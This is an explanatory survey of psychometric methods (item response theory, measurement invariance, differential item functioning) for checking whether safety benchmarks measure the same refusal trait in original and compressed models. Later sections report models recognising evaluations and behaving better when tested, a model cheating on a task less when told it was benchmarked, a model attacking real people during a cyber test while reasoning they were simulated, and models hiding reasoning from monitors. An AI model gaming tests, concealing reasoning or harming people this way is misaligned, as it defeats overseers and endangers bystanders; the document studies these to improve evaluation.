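An auditor can run a stronger check if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of the output distribution with checks in which the auditor and provider share the seed for the model's random draws. The auditor can then compare a reply with the one the trusted copy would have given.

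Cai and colleagues favour *trusted execution environments*, secure areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one slowed the service by less than 3%. The certificate would also have to cover the system prompt and filters, since a hidden jailbreak can make a service dangerous without changing the weights.

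## Measurement invariance: whether a test measures the same thing in both models

Two models can refuse the same share of harmful requests even though one of them is less inclined to refuse. The judge may count that model's garbled replies as refusals, or the model may recognise the test and act more cautiously than usual. So even an evaluator who knows exactly which model is running, and has shown that its refusal rate is within 2 points of the original's, still has to check that the test measures the same thing in both models. Psychologists have this problem when they compare people who took a questionnaire in different languages. They check whether the questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, which means roughly that it works the same way in every group.

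### The trait behind the score

A *latent trait* is an unobserved property that evaluators want a test to measure, such as how strict a model is about refusing requests. Traits matter because most people who rely on a safety result care about untested requests. They assume that something about the model made it refuse the tested requests and will make it refuse others too.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, describes how a trait affects the response to each item. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a safe response as

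P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(trait − b)))

The *difficulty*, b, is the level of the trait at which a model responds safely half the time. The *discrimination*, a, determines how sharply the probability of a safe response rises around that level. Researchers usually set the scale so that the average model has a trait level of 0 and most models fall between −2 and 2.

Suppose a model has a strictness of 0.5, and two requests each have a discrimination of 1.5. One asks plainly for a nerve agent and has a difficulty of −2, because even lax models refuse it. The other hides the same question in a short story and has a difficulty of 1. The model refuses the plain request with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5 × 2.5)), or about 0.98, and the one in the story with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.32.

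Models with similar scores can have very different estimated traits. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted this item response model to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On one benchmark with 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and scores of 0.957 and 0.999 corresponded to traits nearly five units apart. A large gap is reasonable, since the lower score means about 43 unsafe responses and the higher score means one. But an estimate that depends on a single failure is imprecise, and one or two more failures would change it considerably.

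### Equal traits, unequal scores

The psychometrician William Meredith published the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI models, write it as

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

where F is the distribution of the scores X. If a test is invariant, anyone who knows a test-taker's trait can predict its scores just as well without knowing its group. The groups may still have different average scores, provided the whole difference comes from the trait.

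The *factor model* shows how this can fail:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose trait is zero. The loading is how much the score rises for each unit of the trait, and the error covers everything else. Each score could be the share of requests that a model refuses in one category, such as fraud. The factor model suits shares like this better than single yes-or-no items, because a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 for those items.

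Suppose an original and its variant both have a trait of 0.5 and a loading of 0.2, but the original's intercept is 0.60 and the variant's is 0.50. Leaving out the error, their scores are

- original: 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70
- variant: 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60

The variant is as strict as the original model, but it appears less strict because the judge counts fewer refusals. Perhaps it puts a sentence of sympathy before each refusal, and the judge labels some of those replies as partial answers.

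The opposite error, where the scores match but the traits differ, is more dangerous. Suppose the variant's trait is only 0.2, but its intercept is 0.66 because compression makes it produce some gibberish, which the judge counts as refusals. Its score is 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.70, the same as the original's. An equivalence test compares only the scores, so with enough requests the variant would pass at any margin.

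### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | The structure only, such as whether strictness and truthfulness are separate traits in both groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within groups, such as whether extra safety training raises strictness as much in copies as in originals |
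| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average traits, such as whether copies are as strict as originals |
| Strict | The variance of the errors as well | Raw scores, including how widely they spread |

The example with intercepts of 0.60 and 0.50 satisfies metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A copy that has the same intercepts and loadings as its original but responds more erratically would fail only strict invariance.

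*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or the corresponding condition for rating-scale answers. By that standard, equal benchmark averages are not enough to show that two models have equal traits.

To test the levels, researchers fit a series of *nested* models, each a more restricted version of the last. They begin with a model that lets every loading and intercept differ between the groups. Then they force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts and finally the error variances. If a restriction makes the model fit the data much worse, the restriction is probably false.

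Two indices are commonly used to judge fit. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) measures how much better the statistical model explains the correlations between items than a baseline in which all items are unrelated. It is usually between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures the remaining mismatch between the model and the data, so lower is better. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which compared questionnaire answers from people with answers simulated by language models, accepts the next level of invariance only if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses the same limits to compare genders and nationalities on a scale of problematic AI use.

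Suppose an evaluator compares many originals with many copies and gets a CFI of 0.970 with no restrictions, 0.965 with equal loadings and 0.940 when the intercepts must also be equal. Requiring equal loadings lowers CFI by 0.005, which is acceptable, but adding equal intercepts lowers it by another 0.025, which is too much. If RMSEA shows the same pattern, the test has metric but not scalar invariance. The evaluator can then compare the effects of safety training in the two groups, but can't conclude from equal average scores that the copies are as strict as the originals.

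These limits are conventions from studies of people, usually with hundreds of respondents. With a few dozen models, the indices could change a lot by chance, so a small drop in CFI would be weak evidence of invariance.

### What safety benchmarks have in common

Before asking whether a test measures the same trait in two models, an evaluator has to know how many traits it measures. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this question using eight benchmarks and 192 models with about one billion to one trillion weights. They collected one response per model to each of 5,255 items, at temperature zero. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, then looked for common factors in the results of the 134 models with complete scores.

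One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three and named them as follows:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark reward refusals of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor in reverse, because it rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse.
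- **Contextual harm.** This combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

Strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. A single average of all eight benchmarks therefore loses a lot of information. Models that scored high on HarmBench tended to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the two partly cancels out the trait that both benchmarks measure.

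The number of factors is uncertain. With three factors, CFI was good (0.97), but RMSEA never met the usual standard. A separate item-level analysis supported two factors by one criterion and three or more by another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it safe to conclude that there are at least two.

The factors also correspond to how each benchmark scores replies. All four strictness benchmarks use a language model as the judge, both contextual-harm benchmarks look for set phrases, and the truthfulness pair uses two other automatic methods. Some of the difference between the factors may therefore come from the scoring method instead of the models' behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could test this by scoring all the replies with the same judge. They describe the factor names as summaries, not established traits.

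Even a single benchmark can mix several traits, as Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, using its published results for 81 models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67%.

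Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tested how well different statistical models could predict them. They measured the error with log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate traits for plain requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced it to 0.258.

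Suppose a version of HarmBench has 200 plain requests, 100 requests set in scenarios and 100 about copyright. The copyright items could make a distilled student look safer than it is. Whether a model recites a book depends largely on whether it memorised the book, so a model that hasn't memorised it can pass these items without refusing anything.

| | Plain | Scenario | Copyright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
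| Teacher passes | 160 | 70 | 50 | 280 |
| Student passes | 130 | 55 | 95 | 280 |

The student has the same total because it can't recite the books. It passes 45 fewer of the other 300 requests.

Even without the copyright items, two traits predicted the hidden results better than one, but only slightly (a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293). This small difference makes the audit easier to reconcile with the larger study, which treated HarmBench as measuring a single trait. That study used only 296 of the 400 items and seems to have left out the copyright ones.

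Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and found 13 items on which models with the same estimated refusal ability scored differently. Almost all these differences disappeared when they estimated a separate ability for each type of request. Neither study compared a group of original models with a group of their variants, so neither shows whether these benchmarks measure the same thing in quantized or distilled models as in the originals.

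### Shorter tests and borrowed difficulties

Estimated item difficulties can make a safety test much shorter, but only if they also hold for the variant. An *adaptive* test estimates a trait after each response and then picks the most informative remaining item. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about the trait is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the AI model is equally likely to pass or fail. For the AI model with a strictness of 0.5, the story about a nerve agent gives almost ten times as much information as the plain request.

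With about ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random items. Using so few items shortened each benchmark by 97% to 99%. The researchers suggest using short tests to detect changes from fine-tuning or quantization. That would let a developer check many copies with little computation.

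However, the item difficulties come from other models. If compression makes a copy unusually likely to answer requests written as stories, those requests have become harder for it, and the estimate will depend on how many of the ten items are stories. A full benchmark would at least show how the copy handled all the requests.

Item estimates can be unstable even without compression. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, or 68% after a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Some drop is normal when researchers pick the most extreme items, but a developer who reuses published item values should still check them on models similar to the variant.

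### Checking one model at a time

An evaluator can check whether a single model's responses fit the difficulties estimated from other models. Suppose two models each refuse eight of ten harmful requests. One answers the two most cleverly disguised requests, as expected. The other refuses those but answers the two least disguised, which is very improbable under the item response model even though its score is the same. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable a pattern of responses is for a test-taker with a given trait level.

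Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on models instructed to look safer than usual. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold to falsely flag 10% of ordinary models.

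Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of the runs with extra caution throughout. These rates are rough because each comes from only about 30 runs.

Uniform caution is harder to detect because the formula depends only on the trait minus the difficulty. Lowering every difficulty by 1 has exactly the same effect as raising the trait by 1. If a variant's scores are inflated equally on all items, its pattern looks like that of a stricter model, and no analysis of the pattern alone can distinguish the two.

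An **ability-shift** audit compares a new estimate of the trait with an earlier one. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, and a 40-item test detected 84% of these runs. Person-fit and ability shift together detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. For a variant, an evaluator could use the original model's trait estimate as the earlier one. A shift would show that something had changed, but not whether the variant was actually stricter or only scored as if it were.

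The third audit, a **response fingerprint**, compares responses item by item with a stored set from the claimed model, much like measuring churn. A 40-item ability test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The 41 pairs it could not tell apart still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. In a trial with 16 services covering 14 distinct models, fingerprints from 500 items identified 13 of the models.

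Fingerprints need a baseline, because a service doesn't always give the same response to the same item. When items were repeated, a service's responses typically differed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where a small change in wording could push a reply across the scoring threshold. One service kept the same name, but its responses to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items changed in two months, compared with the 2.0% expected by chance for that service.

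These audits can show that a variant responds unusually or has changed, which is a good reason to test it further. A pass is less informative because the cautious behaviour came from simple prompts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to avoid detection.

### Two models are not two groups

Meredith's definition compares groups of test-takers, but an original model and one variant are only two test-takers. If both score 0.70 on a set of requests, the factor model gives two equations, each with an unknown intercept, loading and trait. With a loading of 0.2, a trait of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.60 give that score, but so do a trait of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.66. Adding requests makes each score more precise but doesn't determine which combination is correct.

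To estimate loadings and intercepts, researchers need many test-takers whose traits differ. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a language model should count as one individual or as a population. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are derived from a few base models. Researchers could plausibly form the groups in three ways.

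**Many originals and their variants.** An evaluator could make 4-bit copies of 100 models with the same method, then compare the originals with the copies. This design is the closest to ordinary research on invariance, and it could show whether the method generally changes what a refusal test measures. It is practical with small models because quantizing them takes little computing power.

The main difficulty is finding enough independent originals. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated models. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and doubted that these were enough to estimate items separately for each group. The evaluator would also have to account for the pairing, since each copy resembles its original.

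A finding of invariance would describe the method, not a particular copy. If the effects of rounding cancel across 100 copies, as Kaya's results suggest they might, the group could look invariant even though the test scores are wrong for several of them.

A developer could train ten students from the same teacher and data, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the examples. Any differences between the students would come from chance in training. The nearest equivalent for quantization is to make several quantized copies with different calibration text, as Singh did.

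This is the best way to find out whether a result about one student holds for others made by the same recipe. It is less useful for estimating loadings, because students from one recipe may all be about equally strict, and the evaluator can't see how scores change with a trait that hardly varies. Researchers can vary the trait on purpose, for example by giving some students more examples of refusals than others. They can't do this with people, and Sühr and colleagues see such experiments as a major advantage of studying machines. But training many versions of a frontier model would cost far too much.

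It is much cheaper to run the original 100 times and the variant 100 times and treat each run as a test-taker. Sühr and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. Psychologists use one of the items, about whether the test-taker is inventive, to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 for people, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in their answers (0.60²). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24.

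This is good evidence that the questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing in GPT-4's repeated answers as in different people. It may be weak evidence about differences between models, because all 100 runs used the same weights. In a refusal test, if the evaluator sends each request in a new conversation with fresh random draws, the response to one request can't affect the response to another, so any correlation between items across runs is due to chance, not a common trait. GPT-4's questionnaire answers could be correlated because each new question came with all the earlier questions and answers.

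*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* treats comparisons of repeated runs, prompts and model versions as checks of reliability and stability, not of invariance.

Repeated runs are more useful when there are also many models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 15 runs of each of 25 models to find five traits, including deference and verbosity. Averaging the runs so that each model counted once produced almost the same traits, and 218 of 240 items stayed with the same trait, so the repeated runs evidently hadn't created the pattern. But both analyses used the same 25 models, so their agreement doesn't show that the traits would hold for other models.

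### What an evaluator can test with one pair

An evaluator can test for some breaches of invariance with just one original model and one variant, because the sample consists of replies, not models. The judge is the obvious place to start. The evaluator can have people read several hundred replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and see whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both.

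In the running example, the judge labelled 900 of the original's replies and 895 of the copy's as refusals. Suppose people find that 5 of the original's "refusals" and 45 of the copy's are gibberish. The real totals are 895 and 850, so the copy's refusal rate is 4.5 percentage points lower, not 0.5 as the judge's labels implied. This error is plausible because human raters found far more gibberish from a 2-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B than from the original.

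An evaluator can also vary the system prompt from very permissive to very strict and see whether both models' refusal rates rise by similar amounts. If the variant's rate barely changes, the test may be less sensitive to strictness in that model. But the variant could also be worse at following instructions, so this result would suggest a measurement problem but not prove one.

### When a model recognises the test

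A model that recognises a test may not behave as it does in ordinary use. Its score then depends on its ability to spot tests as well as on the trait evaluators want to measure. If an original and its variant recognise the same requests as tests and react the same way, their scores can still be compared with each other, but not with behaviour in ordinary use. If they differ in either respect, the test is not invariant.

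Suppose an original model refuses 90% of harmful requests in ordinary use and a variant refuses 84%. Each model's refusal rate is 10 percentage points higher on requests it recognises as tests. The original recognises 20% of the test requests, so it scores 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 92%. The variant recognises 80%, so it scores 84 + 0.8 × 10 = 92%, the same as the original, despite refusing 6 percentage points fewer harmful requests in ordinary use.

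Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs of one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% figure doesn't show how far the test scores were wrong.

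In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

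Two closely related models can react very differently to the same sign that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a task they could complete by cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line | Change in points |
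|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 |

The newer model cheated less often with or without the line, but the gap was 23 percentage points without it and 46 with it. An evaluator who used only the labelled version would overstate the improvement. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and its author calls the result very tentative.

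Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. The models that most often wrote down wrong guesses about the purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

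A model that believes nothing is real can also act recklessly. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated recreations of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

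It is therefore hard to predict how recognition will affect a variant's score. A small distilled student might miss signs that its teacher would notice, or it might have learned from the teacher's written reasoning to look for them.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out whether it has recognised a test. AISI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who report these findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a variant mentions tests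 less often than the original, it may be recognising fewer of them or writing less about them.

Comparing behaviour avoids this problem. An evaluator can give both models the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare how much each model's refusal rate changes. If the original's rate is 2 points higher in the benchmark form and the variant's is 8 points higher, the benchmark overstates the variant's refusal rate by 6 points more than the original's. This estimate is unreliable if either model also recognises the ordinary-looking requests as a test, because its refusal rate will then change little between the two forms.

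Records of real use give a more realistic comparison, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study. A developer has such records for a model it already sells, but not for an unreleased variant.

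## Differential item functioning: which requests a variant handles differently

A variant can be about as strict as its original overall but much more likely to answer one kind of request. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers from two groups who have the same level of the trait being measured have different chances of passing it. In a refusal test, the groups could be original models and their 4-bit copies, and a model passes an item by refusing the request.

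A gap between two groups on an item does not by itself show DIF, because one group may have more of the trait. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs gives an example from a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 women and 745 men. The men scored slightly higher overall. On question 8 they were ahead by 7.6 percentage points, but the gap between men and women with similar total scores was small enough to be due to chance. On question 12 the women were ahead by only 3.1 points, but the question did show DIF, because women did better on it than men with the same total score.

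The same distinction applies to models. If 4-bit copies are a little less strict about everything, they will refuse each request less often than the originals do, but no request need show DIF. If the copies refuse less often mainly when requests are written as stories, those requests will show DIF.

### One request and 120 models

Suppose an evaluator makes 4-bit copies of 60 models and gives all 120 models the same refusal test. One request hides a question about a nerve agent in a short story. The evaluator sorts the models into three bands by their overall refusal scores, and each band happens to contain 20 originals and 20 copies.

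| Overall refusal score | Originals: refuse | Originals: answer | Copies: refuse | Copies: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

The standard way to combine the bands is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which comes from medical statistics. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. It estimates a common *odds ratio*, where a group's odds are its refusals divided by its answers. In each band, the evaluator multiplies the originals that refuse by the copies that answer, and divides by the number of models in the band. The sum of these is the top of the fraction. The bottom is the same sum for originals that answer and copies that refuse:

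- top: (10 × 14 + 14 × 11 + 18 × 6)/40 = 402/40 = 10.05
- bottom: (10 × 6 + 6 × 9 + 2 × 14)/40 = 142/40 = 3.55
- common odds ratio: 10.05/3.55 ≈ 2.83

Among models with similar overall scores, the odds that an original refuses this request are nearly three times the odds that a copy does. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops exams, converts the odds ratio to an index that is symmetrical around zero:

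−2.35 × ln(2.83) ≈ −2.4

The minus sign means that copies are less likely to refuse the request than equally strict originals. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, sorts items into three classes by the size of this index, ignoring its sign (*Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*). An item is in class A if the index is below 1 or does not differ significantly from 0. It is in class C, for strong DIF, if the index is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in class B.

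At −2.4, the nerve agent request is well past the size limit for class C, but the evaluator still has to check both significance conditions. If there were no DIF, the originals would account for about half the refusals in each band, or 8 + 11.5 + 16 = 35.5 in total. They actually account for 42. The variance of that total, from the usual formula, is about 6.61, so the test statistic is

(42 − 35.5 − 0.5)²/6.61 ≈ 5.4

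where the 0.5 is a small correction for counting in whole numbers. This is above the 3.84 threshold, so the request is not in class A. It isn't in class C either. The index has a standard error of about 0.97, which puts it only 1.5 standard errors beyond −1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.645. The request is therefore in class B, despite the size of its index. With the same proportions and about 75 models in each group, it would be in class C.

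Briggs's simpler version of the rule uses only the size of the index and would put this request in class C. A less strict rule than the official one may be justified, because Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

The size limits also suit exams better than safety tests. An index of 1, the limit of class A, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53. If originals at some level of strictness refuse a request 80% of the time, equally strict copies could refuse it only about 72% of the time and the request would still be in class A. If the originals refuse it 99% of the time, the copies could answer it about one and a half times as often as the originals do. That may be tolerable for requests about picking locks but not for requests about nerve agents, so an evaluator should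 choose the limit by the harm at stake, as with an equivalence margin.

### When the gap depends on strictness

In the example, the copies refuse less often in all three bands. This is *uniform* DIF, in which one group has the advantage at every level of the trait. In the item response model, the request has a different difficulty for each group.

DIF is *non-uniform* when the size of the gap changes with the trait, and the gap can even reverse. This happens when a request's discrimination differs between the groups. Suppose a request has a difficulty of 0 in both groups, but a discrimination of 1.5 for originals and 0.6 for copies. At a strictness of 1, originals refuse 82% of the time and copies 65%. At a strictness of −1, originals refuse 18% of the time and copies 35%. Compression could cause this if it made replies to the request more erratic, so that they depended less on how strict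 the model was. The Mantel-Haenszel method could miss this because the gaps in the low and high bands would largely cancel.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The evaluator fits three equations for the log-odds of refusal, ln(P/(1 − P)), where the group is 0 for an original and 1 for a copy:

1. b₀ + b₁ × score
2. b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group
3. b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

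If equation 2 fits significantly better than equation 1, group membership matters even when scores are equal, which is evidence of uniform DIF. If equation 3 fits significantly better than equation 2, the gap depends on the score, so the DIF is non-uniform. On question 20 of the mathematics test, adding the group improved Briggs's measure of fit by 18.5, above the 3.84 needed for significance. Adding the last term improved it by only 0.002, so that question's DIF was uniform.

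In the nerve agent example, the odds ratio rises from 2.3 in the low band to 3.9 in the high band. This might mean the strictest models lose the most from compression, but with only 20 originals and 20 copies in each band, the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Cleaning the matching score

The evaluator matches models by their overall refusal score, which comes from the same test being checked for DIF, so requests with DIF can distort the matching. Suppose ten of a test's 50 requests are about chemical weapons. An original model refuses 8 of those ten and 32 of the other 40, for a total of 40. Its copy also refuses 32 of the other 40 but only 3 of the ten, for a total of 35. The evaluator therefore compares the copy with laxer originals that also score 35, perhaps by refusing 7 of the ten and 28 of the other 40. The loss on chemical weapons then looks like 4 refusals instead of 5, and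 the copy seems unusually strict about the other requests.

*Purification* is meant to correct this. The evaluator tests every request for DIF, leaves the flagged ones out of the matching score, sorts the models again by the new score and retests all the requests. The software Briggs describes goes further by giving each flagged item a separate difficulty for each group, and it repeats the cycle until it flags the same items twice in a row. In the example, the original and its copy would both score 32 on the remaining requests, and comparing them would show the full loss of 5 refusals.

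Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can make it worse when the directions are balanced. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also rejected the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate. Purification should be useful for abliterated models, which lose refusals across many topics. It may help less with simple rounding, which made some of Kaya's copies stricter and others laxer. Zwick advises purifying if nothing is known about the likely pattern of DIF.

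### DIF between model families

Researchers published three studies of DIF in language models in 2026. One compares families of models. The other two compare languages, and only one of those two is about safety. None of the three compares an original model with its variants.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines whether the order of two models with nearly equal scores depends on which questions a benchmark contains. It compares five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

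They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two equal groups. In one group, they looked for questions on which some families did better than their general ability predicted, using three rounds of purification. They then rescored the other group's models on the half of the questions with the least DIF, weighted to keep the same mix of topics and difficulty. They repeated this with the groups swapped, so no model's score depended on questions chosen using its own answers. For comparison, they also made 1,000 random selections of questions with the same length and mix.

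The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were at most one percentage point apart.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Order reversed, low-DIF questions | Order reversed, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
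| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, choosing questions with little DIF reversed the order of far more model pairs than choosing questions at random. The overall rankings still barely changed, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched order. No family gained on every benchmark.

This means a lead of half a point doesn't prove that one model is better. The problem matters less for variants, because a quantized copy belongs to the same family as its original. On those four benchmarks, low-DIF questions reversed the order of near-tied pairs within a family only about 10 percentage points more often than random questions did. Zheng and Yang assigned models to families by name, which is risky when people rename models or distill one company's model into another's.

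The DIF was real but only partly repeatable. Of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the accounts, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Zheng and Yang then had two language models label the content of 250 pairs of questions, each with one high-DIF question and a similar question without it. None of ten features, such as whether a question involved space or time, reliably distinguished the high-DIF questions from the others. An evaluator who finds DIF between originals and copies may likewise know which requests are affected but not why.

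### DIF between languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same harmful request is harder to handle safely in some languages than in others. They put 315 requests in each of ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and a judge model scored the roughly 1.9 million responses. They extended the two-parameter item response model so that a request's difficulty had three parts: its difficulty in English, an amount for the language as a whole, and an amount for that request in that language, which is the differential item functioning (DIF).

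An estimated 44% of the requests checked were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the most DIF were more often about physical matters, such as theft and weapons, than about abstract ones, such as discrimination. Six had serious translation errors, including one where hot-wiring a car had become warming it up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in DIF overall.

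The usual methods failed on these data. When Zhang and colleagues tried purification on the requests that were neither almost always safe nor almost never safe, no requests were left to match on, because nearly every one shifted in at least one language. The Mantel-Haenszel method gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of request and language, and nearly all the rest fell into ETS class C. The researchers instead chose the 40 requests that changed least across languages as *anchors*, items that fix a common scale, and let even those shift slightly.

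In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied changes in difficulty on ordinary tests. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 open models with fewer than 20 billion weights, and 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 such models. For each language, they used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors and tested whether the rest differed in difficulty from their English versions.

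On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. For a question with DIF, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points. The high share for mathematics is surprising because the calculation should be the same in any language.

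Both language studies tested the same models on different wordings. An original and its variant are given the same wording, so a bad translation can't explain why they differ. The studies are a warning about the method more than about variants, because they show that many items can shift at once, which is when matching works worst.

### Why a flagged request should usually stay in the test

In school testing, DIF suggests that a question may be unfair. For example, a mathematics problem about the rules of a sport might be harder for people who have never watched the sport, even if they are just as good at mathematics. Briggs advises against using a class C question unless experts in the subject can justify it. NCES reports that specialists who reviewed the class C questions in the 2018 national test of US history judged none of them biased and kept them all.

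In a safety test, the same flag may be the most important result. If 4-bit copies answer a disguised question about nerve agents more readily than originals that are equally strict overall, the flag has exposed a danger hidden by the average, not an unfair question.

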